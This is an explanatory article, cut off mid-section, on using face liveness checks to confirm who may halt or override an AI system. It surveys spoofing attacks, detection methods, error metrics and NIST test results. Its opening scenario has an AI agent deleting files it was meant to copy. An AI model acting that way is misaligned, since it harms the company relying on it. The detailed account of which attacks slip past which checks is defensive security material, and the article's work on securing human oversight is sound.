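# Face liveness checks as a model for authenticating the people who can stop or override an AI system

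## What a face check would have to prove before an AI system is stopped

Face verification compares a live camera image with one stored face to test a claim such as "I am operator A". Phones use it to unlock, and banks use it to check customers who open accounts from home. A photograph of operator A can also match the stored face, so engineers pair the comparison with presentation-attack detection (PAD), a set of automatic checks that decide whether the camera sees a live face or an attack. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a copy or a disguise, such as a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask, to interfere with the system's decision. PAD for faces is also called liveness detection or anti-spoofing. Researchers have long tested these checks and seen them fail. Their results bear on the newer problem of confirming that an order to halt an AI system comes from someone entitled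 to give it.

Suppose a company is using an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step work with little supervision, to move its customer records to new servers. Late at night, an operator at a console sees the agent deleting files it should have copied, and she types the command to halt it. A camera sits above her screen, and its software has a few seconds to help decide whether the agent should obey.

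Her command raises four separate questions:

1. Liveness: is there a live person in front of the camera?
2. Identity: is that person the one who enrolled as operator A?
3. Entitlement: may operator A give this command to this system?
4. Intent: does she mean to give it now?

Face verification with presentation attack detection (PAD) checks only liveness and identity, not authority. Suppose operator A moved to the payroll team last month and lost her authority over the servers. A perfect face check will still pass her, because she is alive and is operator A.

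A face check can't prove intent either, because a camera can capture people who are busy with something else. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's rules for logging in to its systems, gives the example of a phone's front camera, which can easily capture its owner's face while she is doing something other than logging in. Where that can happen, the guidelines also require an explicit act, such as tapping a button. A console camera has the same problem throughout a shift. The typed command is some evidence of intent, provided that the person typing is the person on camera.

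### From a stored face to a decision

The check starts at enrolment, well before any emergency. Someone confirms who operator A is, a camera takes her picture, and a neural network converts the picture into a list of numbers called a template, which the system stores under her name. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) uses three such networks, each of which produces 512 numbers per face. Every later step depends on enrolment, because if the wrong person enrols as operator A, the system will reliably recognise that person as her.

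The camera at the console captures a new image, and the software computes two scores from it. PAD gives a liveness score, which reflects how closely the capture resembles a live face rather than a print, a screen or a mask. The matcher turns the image into a list of 512 numbers and gives a match score, which measures how close that list is to the template, usually by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors). Two pictures of the same person tend to score higher than pictures of two different people.

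The software then compares each score with its own threshold and reports a live operator A only if the capture passes both. It needs both scores because a sharp photograph of operator A should score well on the face match, and the night cleaner should score well on liveness.

The matcher can go wrong in two ways. A false match happens when it accepts a different person who makes no effort to deceive it, and a false non-match when it rejects the right person. Write *s* for the match score and *t* for the threshold:

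- false match rate = the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when the two faces belong to different people
- false non-match rate = the probability that *s* < *t* when they belong to the same person

Raising the threshold *t* lets fewer strangers through but rejects more poor captures of the real operator, and lowering it does the reverse. Lighting, head angle, glasses and lack of sleep all lower the real operator's score, and some strangers look like the operator, so the two sets of scores overlap. As long as they do, no value of *t* brings both error rates to zero. A better matcher can reduce both rates by shrinking the overlap.

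The experiments by Benjamin and colleagues show the size of the exchange. With one of their networks, a strict setting accepted 93.4% of genuine pairs of photographs and none of the impostor pairs. A looser setting accepted 96.6% of the genuine pairs and 3.8% of the impostors. False non-matches therefore fell from 6.6% to 3.4%, and the price was a false match rate that went from zero to nearly one in 26. (They changed an error-correction setting and not a bare threshold, but the trade is the same.)

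Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, at a single fixed threshold, and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. A system at both limits rejects the right person 500 times as often as it admits a given stranger. They explain that designers usually accept more false rejections because a rejected user can try again or log in another way. That reasoning works for someone trying to read her tax records, but it is weaker for someone trying to stop an AI system that is deleting files. They don't discuss that second case, so this is an inference from their argument.

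The one-in-10,000 figure applies only to someone who "makes no effort to deceive". It is roughly the chance that the cleaner passes for operator A by sitting down at the console. It doesn't measure the chance that someone gets through by holding up operator A's photograph, and Temoshok and colleagues give this as a reason why a false match rate cannot, on its own, justify confidence in who is logging in. PAD is meant to catch such attacks, but it can miss an attack or flag a genuine face, and those false alarms add to the matcher's wrongful rejections. If the matcher wrongly rejects 5% of genuine attempts and the liveness check independently flags an illustrative 5%, the operator gets through 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or about 90%.

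### Recognising the operator and obeying her

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which establishes what that person may do. The glossary by Temoshok and colleagues defines authorising as deciding to grant access, typically by having software evaluate the person's attributes. A job role would be one such attribute. A face doesn't show this information, so it has to come from a record of who may halt which system, and somebody has to keep that record current.

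Banks may often have no record of who is authorized to stop an AI system. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, write that few banks can say who has the authority to stop one that has gone wrong. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, so they have an interest in the gap being large. In the firm's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either regulatory reporting of AI failures or kill-switch protocols as the area where they felt least prepared, but this figure, their main one, doesn't show how many chose kill-switch protocols. Their point about vendors doesn't depend on the survey. Banks get much of their AI from vendors, and if the contract leaves the power to take a system offline with the vendor, the bank's own named officer has no real authority over it, even if a face check correctly identifies her.

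Authority to stop an AI system can also vary in scope. With Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A firm might sensibly let any engineer on shift halt a session but only three or four people halt the whole account, and all of them would pass the same face check.

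### Stop, override and restart

The type of command matters as well as its reach. A stop command orders a system to halt. An override command replaces or reverses what the system is doing. A restart command lets it run again after a halt. In the case of the vanishing files, the operator might stop the agent, or override it by reversing the deletions and telling it to leave one folder alone. If she stops it, somebody will have to decide the next morning whether the move can resume. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, classes all three commands as "control", which means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed.

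Lawmakers have focused mostly on stopping and overriding AI systems. Under the current version of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article has no matching provision for restart. These duties do not apply yet. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category of system. In the United States, a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means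 to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

Some companies already have people who can stop an AI system. Axios reports that a monitoring system at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Anyone who can log in as a person authorized to stop or override an AI system can give that person's commands. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists the credentials of oversight personnel among the assets to protect, and counts shutdown commands among the interventions those personnel can make. Staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote this threat model with two academic researchers.

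### What evidence there is

There is plenty of evidence about face checks, much of it from standards bodies and independent evaluations. The evidence about halting AI systems is thinner and consists of statutes, bills, and companies' descriptions of their own tools. Axios, for instance, describes what OpenAI's responders and MuleSoft's customers can halt, but not how any of them prove who they are.

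A short search of preprints and the web found no published test or deployment of face verification for stopping, overriding or restarting an AI system. Unpublished ones may exist, since a company that used face verification this way might well not disclose it. For now, any lesson for AI shutdown drawn from the record of face checks is an inference from other settings.

The closest work concerns giving AI agents permission to act. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which the operator's face must match a stored template before an agent will activate. They argue that a cryptographic key proves only that someone has the key, not who that person is. Their feasibility results, however, are for a blockchain registry of agents and a method for proving which code an agent is running, not for the face check.

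Benjamin and colleagues describe the face matching in more detail. When a user hands an agent a task, their system encodes the agent's identity and the limits of the task as a string of bits, *A*, using an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for software to repair a certain share of errors. A fresh capture of the user's face yields a second string, *b*′. The system combines the two by exclusive-or, which flips each bit of *A* where *b*′ has a 1, and the agent carries the result as a token. Later, an identity service combines the token with the user's stored template, *b*, which produces *A* with errors exactly where *b* and *b*′ differ. If the faces are close enough, the code repairs the errors and recovers the agent's identity and task limits. Otherwise, the output is unusable. This system therefore has a threshold too, set by the number of errors the code can repair.

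The best reported result was a 96% true match rate with no false matches, on a set of frontal photographs. Every rate reported for that set is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind. Zero false matches in 500 comparisons is compatible with an actual false match rate of up to about 0.6%, which is 60 times the ceiling in the US guidelines. With the same network and setting, 0.12% of impostors were accepted on a second set of photographs. On a third set, with varied poses, expressions and lighting, the true match rate dropped to about 89%.

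Benjamin and colleagues describe biometric signals as "strong and irrefutable evidence of user presence", which is a large claim given that they did not test their system's liveness check. None of their main experiments includes a presentation attack. They write more cautiously that, to their knowledge, the use of biometrics for human control of AI agents is not yet well explored. The token in their design records that a user faced a camera when she delegated a task, and the agent may present it after she has left, whereas an operator who orders a halt has to show that she is at the console now.

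## Photo, replay and mask attacks, and the liveness checks built against them

A matcher that keeps to the US limit of one false match in 10,000 can still accept a good picture of operator A. In *Face Presentation Attack Detection aka Face Anti-Spoofing*, a lecture from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, Marcel (2025) reports how often five face matchers with no liveness check accepted presentation attacks. Three well-known neural networks, VGG-Face, LightCNN and FaceNet, accepted 97.0%, 99.8% and 99.9% of the attacks. The other two accepted 87.8% and 94.4%.

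The weakness comes from the same training that makes a matcher good. Engineers give a network many pictures of the same people, taken with different cameras and in different lighting, and adjust it until all the pictures of one person produce nearly the same list of numbers. The network learns to ignore whatever varies between pictures of the same person, such as lighting, blur, compression and lens tint. Those are also most of the differences between operator A and a photograph of her, so the matcher handles a print of her face like any other picture of her taken in slightly odd conditions.

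Marcel concludes that matchers become more vulnerable as they become more accurate. Five systems are too few to establish a trend, but the way matchers learn gives some reason to expect one. Either way, a better matcher won't remove the vulnerability, and exploiting it doesn't take an expert. Marcel recounts that in 2019 a group of primary school children in China opened face-recognition lockers with a photograph of the owner.

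The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on presentation attacks separates impostors, who want the system to recognise them as someone else, from concealers, who want it not to recognise them. Anyone else trying to give commands as operator A is an impostor, so concealment matters much less here. The standard also treats liveness detection, which checks whether a living person is present at the point of capture, as only one part of presentation attack detection (PAD). An attacker made up to look like operator A would pass that check.

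### What each attack copies

*A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) sorts impersonation attacks into photos, video replays and three-dimensional masks.

A photo, whether on paper or as a still on a screen, reproduces what the matcher measures, namely the shape and spacing of the facial features and roughly their colouring. However, it is flat and has no pulse or movement of its own. One camera captured operator A, a printer or screen reproduced the image, and the console camera then captured that reproduction. Each step loses some detail or adds marks.

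Unlike a photo, a replayed video can show a face blinking, changing expression and turning, and a good enough recording even contains the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin. But the screen is still flat, and it emits light, whereas a face only reflects it. An ordinary recording also can't respond to an instruction chosen after it was filmed.

A mask has the depth that a photo or screen lacks. The wearer's head moves naturally, and Marcel notes that some custom masks also allow some facial movement. But a mask can't easily reproduce the blood flow in living skin or the way skin reflects light. In 2020, Ming and colleagues thought mask attacks were far less common than photo or replay attacks, but expected them to spread.

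Each type of attack therefore differs from a live face in its own way. Ming and colleagues knew of no agreed method that detected every type, which is why the field has so many partial ones.

### What the checks measure

Surface texture was the most widely used cue when Ming and colleagues wrote their survey, partly because it requires only one colour image. A classic technique called local binary patterns compares each pixel with its neighbours, recording a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each that is darker. With eight neighbours, every pixel gets an eight-digit code that describes the surface at that spot, such as an edge, a speck or a smooth patch. The software then counts how often each code occurs.

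In 2011, Määttä and colleagues applied three versions of this method to face images 64 pixels square, producing a list of 833 counts per face. They fed the lists to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two sets of examples, in this case live faces and attacks. A new capture passes or fails depending on which side of the boundary it falls. Reproduced faces tend to have coarser, smoother texture than real ones, and a photographed screen can show moiré patterns, wavy bands that appear where the screen's pixel grid and the camera's overlap. Texture checks do worst against masks with a realistic surface. Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022) add in *Face Presentation Attack Detection* that texture checks need a sharp image and start rejecting genuine users when the image is poor.

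Measuring depth is a more direct way to catch anything flat. A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to bounce back from each part of the scene, and a structured-light camera projects a pattern and measures how the surface distorts it. Both produce a map of distances, and the software flags an attack if the map shows a flat surface where there should be a nose and cheeks. Masks are the hardest attacks to catch this way because they have those features too.

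Ordinary cameras can estimate depth from movement. Suppose operator A's nose is 50 cm from the lens and her ears are 60 cm away (illustrative figures). When she shifts slightly to one side, her nose moves 60/50, or 1.2 times, as far across the image as her ears do. All parts of a flat photo held square to the camera move by the same amount. In 2005, Kollreider and colleagues used such differences to compute a liveness score between 0 and 1 from the motion of separate parts of the face. Their method could detect even bent photos, but glasses could cause errors, and it failed on most replayed videos because a recording of a turning head already contains the right pattern of movement. Depth cameras have a different weakness, which is that masks can defeat them.

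Near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, can be used to test what the surface in front of the camera is made of. This check needs an infrared-sensitive camera and usually an infrared lamp. The software measures how strongly each part of the face reflects the light and flags a capture whose pattern doesn't look like skin. According to Ming and colleagues, electronic displays appear almost uniformly dark under near-infrared, so a replayed face nearly disappears. Masks are harder to detect. Marcel reports that longer infrared wavelengths, around 1,450 nanometres, separate skin from other objects well, and that even low-resolution sensors for that range greatly improve detection, though few consoles are likely to have one.

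A screen can also supply the test light. In the version that Yu and colleagues describe for phones, the screen flashes bright colours while the camera films the face, and the software treats it as an attack if the reflected colours don't match those just displayed. An old recording of operator A will normally fail because it shows the light that fell on her when it was filmed. The check is probably weakest against masks, though Yu and colleagues don't say which attack it handles worst. A mask is a solid object in front of the screen, so it reflects the right colours at the right moment, and it also has the right shape for the light to fall across.

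Some checks look for involuntary signs of life, such as blinking. Ming and colleagues note that people blink 15 to 30 times a minute, and that a camera taking 15 frames a second will catch at least two frames of each blink. In 2007, Pan and colleagues built a model that accepts a face as live if the eyes go from open to closed to open in a short video. It rejects ordinary photos but accepts replayed video, because the person in the recording blinks too.

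It is also slow for an emergency. If blinks came at random at those rates, the chance of seeing none in a three-second capture would be between about 22% and 47%, and the software would have to make the operator wait or reject her. (Real blinks are not quite random, so this is only a rough guide.)

The pulse is a better involuntary sign for detecting masks. Each heartbeat changes how much light the skin absorbs, too slightly for most people to see but enough for a camera to record. In 2016, Li and colleagues averaged the red, green and blue values separately over the lower half of the face in each frame, filtered out changes too fast or slow to be a heartbeat, and measured how much of the remaining signal lay at each frequency. A live face with a pulse of 72 beats a minute should show a peak at 1.2 cycles a second, while most masks block the signal and produce something closer to noise. A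 support vector machine used the shape of this spectrum to decide whether the face was live.

Other researchers have tried to make the signal more reliable. One group, also in 2016, checked whether different parts of the face pulsed in step, and another, in 2017, measured two patches of background to subtract any flicker in the room lights. Yu and colleagues still describe the method as sensitive to head motion, lighting and video quality. It is weakest against a high-quality replay, which can carry operator A's real pulse from the recording.

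The remaining checks ask the person to do something, such as turn her head, smile or read out some digits. The software then compares the movement in the video with the request. In 2007, Kollreider and colleagues built a check that displayed random digits and read the user's lips. If the request is four random digits and the lip-reading is perfect, an earlier recording of someone saying four digits has one chance in 10,000 of matching. Lip-reading software makes mistakes, so the real protection would be weaker.

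Checks that ask a person to perform an action do badly against masks and deepfakes. A person in a mask can follow instructions, and Ming and colleagues do not list masks among the attacks that this method detects. They also warned that deepfakes, in which software puts one person's face onto another person's movements, could produce the requested action. A deepfake shown to the camera on a screen is a kind of replay attack, but feeding it into the data stream behind the camera is an injection attack, which is a different problem. Ming and colleagues found it encouraging that pulse and texture checks could detect some deepfakes, but the studies they cite are from 2019 and 2020 and tested the deepfakes of that time.

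### Passive, active, and the cases in between

Schuckers (2025), in *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud*, a talk by the director of a US research centre on identification technology, sets out the three categories of liveness detection in the ISO/IEC standard:

- Liveness with no challenge: the system examines whatever the camera captures. Texture, depth and spontaneous blinking all belong here.
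- Involuntary response: the system changes something and measures a reaction that the person doesn't control, such as coloured light on her skin or the change in her pupils.
- Voluntary response: the system asks for an action, such as blinking at a set moment or saying certain words.

The same cue can appear in more than one category. A blink, for example, is evidence gathered without a challenge if it is spontaneous, and a voluntary response if it is made on request.

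Vendors mostly describe checks as "passive", which usually means that the user does nothing special, or "active", which means that she has to do something. Schuckers points out that the standard does not define "active", and this matters for involuntary checks. A check that flashes colours requires no action from the user, so a vendor could fairly call it passive. But *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test of passive software by the US standards institute NIST, excluded methods that vary the lighting. A good result in that test is therefore not evidence about "passive" products that use coloured light. The term "liveness detection" is also ambiguous, since Yu and colleagues at one point use it only for interactive checks.

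A check with no challenge can establish that an image looks like a live face. A random colour or digit sequence also gives some evidence that the face is in front of the camera now, which is its main advantage for authenticating someone who is stopping an AI system. This is an inference from how the checks work, and it holds only as far as the software can read the response correctly. The challenge takes time and attention, and the operator has little of either at that moment. None of the categories of check can determine the operator's intent, according to a note to the ISO/IEC definition of PAD.

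Checks also differ in the equipment they need. Software-based PAD, as Ngan and colleagues define it, works only on the image or video, so it can run on a remote server and accept pictures from almost any camera. Hardware-based PAD uses extra signals from dedicated equipment, such as a depth sensor, an infrared lamp or flashing lights. One example is Apple's Face ID, whose camera takes flat images and depth maps in a random order and projects a pattern specific to the device, according to the company's 2017 security guide, which Schuckers quotes.

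Yu and colleagues rate the main types of camera against each attack. The ratings are their judgement and not measured error rates.

| Camera | Print | Replay | 3D mask | Coping with lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | Medium | Medium | Medium | Poor |
| Depth (time of flight) | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Depth (structured light) | Good | Good | Poor | Medium |
| Near-infrared | Good | Good | Medium | Good |
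| Colour and near-infrared | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Colour and depth | Good | Good | Medium | Medium |
| Colour, near-infrared and depth | Good | Good | Good | Good |

Colour and near-infrared cameras are each rated "medium" against masks but "good" together, presumably because a mask with the right colour may still reflect infrared differently from skin. Adding depth sensing improves only the pair's tolerance of distance, from "medium" to "good", and makes the system expensive. If the ratings are right, the cheaper pair looks sensible for a console, where the operator sits at a fairly constant distance.

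A company can choose the camera for its own control room, but it has much less choice if the operator has to use her own phone to stop an agent. The liveness check may then have to rely on software and an ordinary colour camera.

### From an image to a score

Early methods relied on a cue that a researcher had chosen. Most newer ones use a neural network that learns which cues matter from thousands of labelled captures. The software finds the face and crops the image around it. The network then passes the pixels through many layers of weighted sums to produce a single number *p*, which can be read as the probability that the capture is genuine.

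To train it, engineers label each example *y* = 1 for genuine or *y* = 0 for an attack and compute a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a genuine face, only the first term counts. The penalty is about 0.11 if the network gives the face *p* = 0.9 and about 1.61 if it gives *p* = 0.2. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, until the network gives high values of *p* to most genuine examples and low values to most attacks.

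That formula has no term for skin or depth, so the network can use anything that separates the two sets of training images. Yu and colleagues warn that it easily picks up irrelevant patterns such as the background or the bezel of a tablet. One remedy is to train the network to produce more detailed output. It can classify each small patch of the image as real or fake, or estimate a depth map of the whole face, where the correct answer for a flat attack is zero everywhere. The penalty is then the average error across the map, so spotting the edge of a tablet is no longer enough. The depth version doesn't help with masks, because they have depth like a real face.

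Ngan and colleagues asked developers to report scores from −1 to +1, where +1 indicates complete confidence that the image shows an attack. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the liveness score *p* described earlier, so a network that produces *p* could report 1 − 2*p*. The system owner then picks a threshold and flags everything above it. If the software failed to process an image at all, Ngan and colleagues counted it as an attack and gave it a score of +1. That policy is reasonable for a bank account, but on an operator's console, a dirty camera lens would then prevent the operator from stopping the agent.

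Since different checks miss different attacks, it makes sense to combine them. The simplest way is to add up their scores and compare the total with a single threshold:

*S* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

The scores below are invented. Three checks use the scale from −1 to +1, and the system flags any total above 0.

| Presentation | Texture | Depth | Pulse | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A in dim light | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | Passes |
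| Replayed video | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +1.1 | Flagged |
| Mask | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.5 | Flagged |
| Mask with a more realistic surface | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.9 | −0.1 | Passes |

With the same cut-off of 0, the sum gets the first three rows right, but each check alone gets at least one of them wrong. Texture flags the real operator, depth passes the mask, and pulse passes the replay.

Adding the scores fails on the last row, where the pulse check detects the attack but the other two scores outweigh it. Letting any one check reject a capture would catch that mask, but would also reject operator A because of her dim lamp. Lowering the threshold for the sum to −0.2 would work in this tiny example, but with real data it would flag more genuine people. Adding scores also assumes that they are on comparable scales. If one check's scores ran from −10 to +10, the others would hardly affect the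 sum.

Ngan and colleagues tried the simple sum on four of the algorithms submitted to them. The combination matched or beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack in their test. But they chose the four from the top performers in that same test, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

The liveness score and the match score can also be combined. Yu and colleagues distinguish a serial design, in which only captures that pass PAD reach the matcher, from a parallel one, in which both run at once and the system merges their scores. In Marcel's examples, merging cut the share of attacks accepted by four systems from around 90% to between about 3% and 6%. If the system simply added the scores, though, a very good likeness could get a match score high enough to make up for a poor liveness score. Keeping a separate threshold for each score avoids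 this and also lets the system tell operator A which of the two checks she failed.

### From hand-designed cues to pretrained models

In one of the first liveness checks, in 2004, Li and colleagues separated coarse from fine detail in face images. They found that printed photos had less fine detail than live faces, so they flagged any image that fell below a threshold. The method worked only on small, low-resolution photos. Over the next decade, researchers added checks based on blinking, motion, lip-reading, texture and image quality, each based on a guess about how a copy would differ from a live face.

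To compare such methods, researchers needed shared test images. The earliest public dataset that Yu and colleagues list, NUAA, appeared in 2010 and contained photos of 15 people. Later datasets for ordinary cameras, up to 2015, had no more than 50 people each and included only prints and replays. A small dataset with masks and depth images came out in 2013. By 2020, CelebA-Spoof had more than 600,000 images of 10,177 people. Masks remained harder to collect, and HiFiMask, from 2021, has over 50,000 videos but only 75 people.

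Larger datasets suited deep networks, which learn their own cues but need many examples. Early networks, trained from scratch on small datasets, tended to memorise them. Researchers then took networks already trained to recognise everyday objects and adapted them to faces. Marcel lists a 2019 network, trained patch by patch, that outperformed texture and image-quality methods. Marcel also lists a 2021 vision transformer, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other, which did even better on attacks missing from its training data.

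In January 2025 Marcel still did not consider PAD a solved problem, mainly because detectors cope badly with new kinds of attack. Much of the work since then has tried to use the broader knowledge of images in foundation models, which are very large networks pretrained on huge and varied collections of pictures. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (April 2026) compared several that use images alone and need less computation than models that also handle text. DINOv2 with Registers did well, apparently because it preserves the fine detail that reveals a copy.

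In July, *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested such models by linear probing, which leaves the large network unchanged and trains only a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the network's outputs. If this layer can separate live faces from attacks, the network had learned the relevant differences before anyone gave it an example of an attack. *DINOFAS* (2026), from November, centres its training on genuine faces. This is appealing because attacks keep changing, while real faces stay much the same.

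## How liveness checks are tested and what error rates they reach

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* that developers can train liveness checks on public datasets, so a product may score better on those datasets than on new faces. Independent evaluators avoid this problem by photographing new volunteers or using pictures that no developer has seen.

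Evaluators also have to choose how closely a test matches real use. In a technology test, they run the software on stored pictures, which is cheap and gives every product the same inputs. In a scenario test, volunteers use the product in a mock-up of the real setting, so the results also reflect awkward angles and misread instructions. An operational test measures the product in actual use. NIST ran a technology test in 2023, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run both technology and scenario tests.

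### APCER, BPCER and IAPAR

The results come as fractions with unwieldy names:

- Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks of one type that the liveness check passes as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type
- Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations that the liveness check flags as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations
- Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) = impostor attacks of one type that the whole system accepts ÷ all impostor attacks of that type

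Suppose a tester shows the console camera 200 replayed videos of operator A and 50 masks of her face, and operator A logs in normally 400 times (all the numbers are invented). The liveness check passes 4 of the videos and 10 of the masks, and it flags 12 of the genuine log-ins. Its APCER is 4/200, or 2%, for replays and 10/50, or 20%, for masks. Its BPCER is 12/400, or 3%. If all 4 videos but only 6 of the 10 masks also match operator A's template, the IAPAR is 4/200, or 2%, for replays and 6/50, or 12%, for masks.

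An APCER means little without the BPCER that goes with it. A check that passes everybody has a perfect BPCER of 0% and an APCER of 100%. On the scale that Ngan and colleagues used, where a higher score means a more suspicious image, the system flags everything at or above a threshold *T*:

- APCER(*T*) = the share of attack scores below *T*
- BPCER(*T*) = the share of genuine scores at or above *T*

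With a higher *T*, the check rejects fewer genuine users but misses more attacks. Ngan and colleagues therefore report each error rate with the other fixed at 1%. The APCER at a 1% BPCER is meant for uses such as automated border gates, where false alarms are a serious problem, and the BPCER at a 1% APCER is meant for uses such as bank accounts, where missed attacks are a serious problem. An operator's console doesn't fit either description well, because a missed attack and a wrongful rejection could both do serious damage there.

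APCER is calculated separately for each type of attack, because an average over several types depends on how many of each the tester included. In the NIST test, 207 of the 7,935 impersonation images showed silicone masks, not counting a cropped copy of one set. An algorithm that missed every mask and caught everything else would have had an average miss rate of only 2.6%, which would hide its complete failure to detect silicone masks.

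No mix of attacks is the correct one for calculating an average error rate. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018), a survey of the same problem in eye scanners, argues that testers can hardly collect a representative sample of even one type of attack, since nobody knows all the ways an attacker might prepare it. According to the survey, the ISO/IEC testing standard of the time recommended testing each type separately and treating a type as successful if even one attack got through. The standard also recommended publishing details such as the testers' skill alongside the error rates.

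APCER measures how often attacks pass the liveness check, while IAPAR measures how often they pass both the liveness check and the matcher. A mask that looks alive but not much like operator A counts towards APCER but not IAPAR. The difference should be small for photographs, because the five matchers in Marcel's lecture accepted most presentation attacks and would probably have accepted most of the ones that passed a liveness check.

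The two rates can also differ in what counts as one trial. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules an industry group uses to certify biometric log-ins, measures IAPAR per transaction. A transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the person, and it may include several attempts. If a system allows three attempts per transaction, an attacker gets three chances to cause one error, so the IAPAR could exceed an APCER measured on single images.

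To earn the higher grade of FIDO certificate, a log-in system must keep its IAPAR at or below 7% for each of 14 attack types. The lower grade allows 15%. These limits are much stricter than those in the draft rules of early 2018, which required less than 20% for most attack types and less than 50% for the rest. Even so, a system with the higher grade may let through one in 15 impostor attacks of a type that the laboratory has tested.

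### The 2023 NIST evaluation

Forty-five developers sent 82 algorithms to NIST in January and February 2023 for detecting attacks in ordinary colour pictures. Ngan and colleagues ran them on about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 genuine ones, none of which the developers had seen. Nearly all were still images. All 82 algorithms were meant to detect impersonation, and 27 were also meant to detect people hiding their identity.

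All the attacks were of publicly known types. NIST had planned to keep every type secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test, but it later named the types that several developers could detect well. The unnamed types are therefore mostly the ones the algorithms had trouble detecting, so the named results alone make detection look more accurate than it was.

The table gives the impersonation results for still images. All percentages except those in the fifth column are miss rates (APCER) with false alarms held to 1%.

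| Attack type | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth best | Lowest BPCER when APCER is 1% | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen photo | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0% |
| The same, cropped | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Unnamed Type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Unnamed Type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
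| Unnamed Type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 20% | 10% |

Four algorithms caught every print and screen photo, and one caught every silicone mask. But the best algorithm on Type 4 attacks missed about one in eight. To miss only one in a hundred, a system would have had to flag at least a fifth of genuine people. The median algorithm was much worse than the top ones, missing about 90% of Type 1 attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

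In NIST's original photos, the edge of the print or tablet was usually visible, along with the hands holding it. When NIST cropped the same photos to remove both, every algorithm's error rate went up. One algorithm from Alice Biometrics had caught all 1,417 originals but finished outside the top ten on the cropped set, which means it missed at least 6%. It had probably learned to look for the frame, the kind of shortcut that Yu and colleagues warned about. The iris survey recommends that evaluators report what they did to keep such cues out of their test data.

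An algorithm's rank could also depend heavily on how NIST counted failures to process an image. One iProov entry ranked first of 82 on Type 1 when the threshold was set to miss 1% of attacks. When false alarms were limited to 1% instead, it tied for last, with an APCER of 100%. The software had failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, and NIST counted each failure as a false alarm, so no threshold could bring its BPCER down to 1%.

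Summing four algorithms' scores matched or beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, but the gain varied widely. Misses on Type 1 fell from 7% to 0.4%, which suggests that the four were failing on different images. Misses on Type 4 fell only from 13% to 10%, perhaps because two of the four were already weak on that type. Combining algorithms also takes longer. On NIST's servers, each algorithm took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds on a single picture, so running all four would take about 11 seconds in sequence or just under 4 in parallel.

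Many algorithms, but not all, made fewer errors with video than with still images. In a comparison using 79 attacks, one algorithm's miss rate fell from 3% with stills to 1% with video, while another's rose from 1% to 4%. Each attack accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so the first change amounts to one or two attacks and the second to two or three. Ngan and colleagues also compared false alarms by race and sex and found no consistent pattern across algorithms.

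These results are more than three years old and cover only passive software. They are better evidence of how much products and attack types differ than of what the best system can do today.

### The Homeland Security demonstration

DHS tests liveness checks as part of remote identity validation, in which a person alone with a phone proves their identity to an organisation. An operator who has to stop an AI agent from home would be in much the same position.

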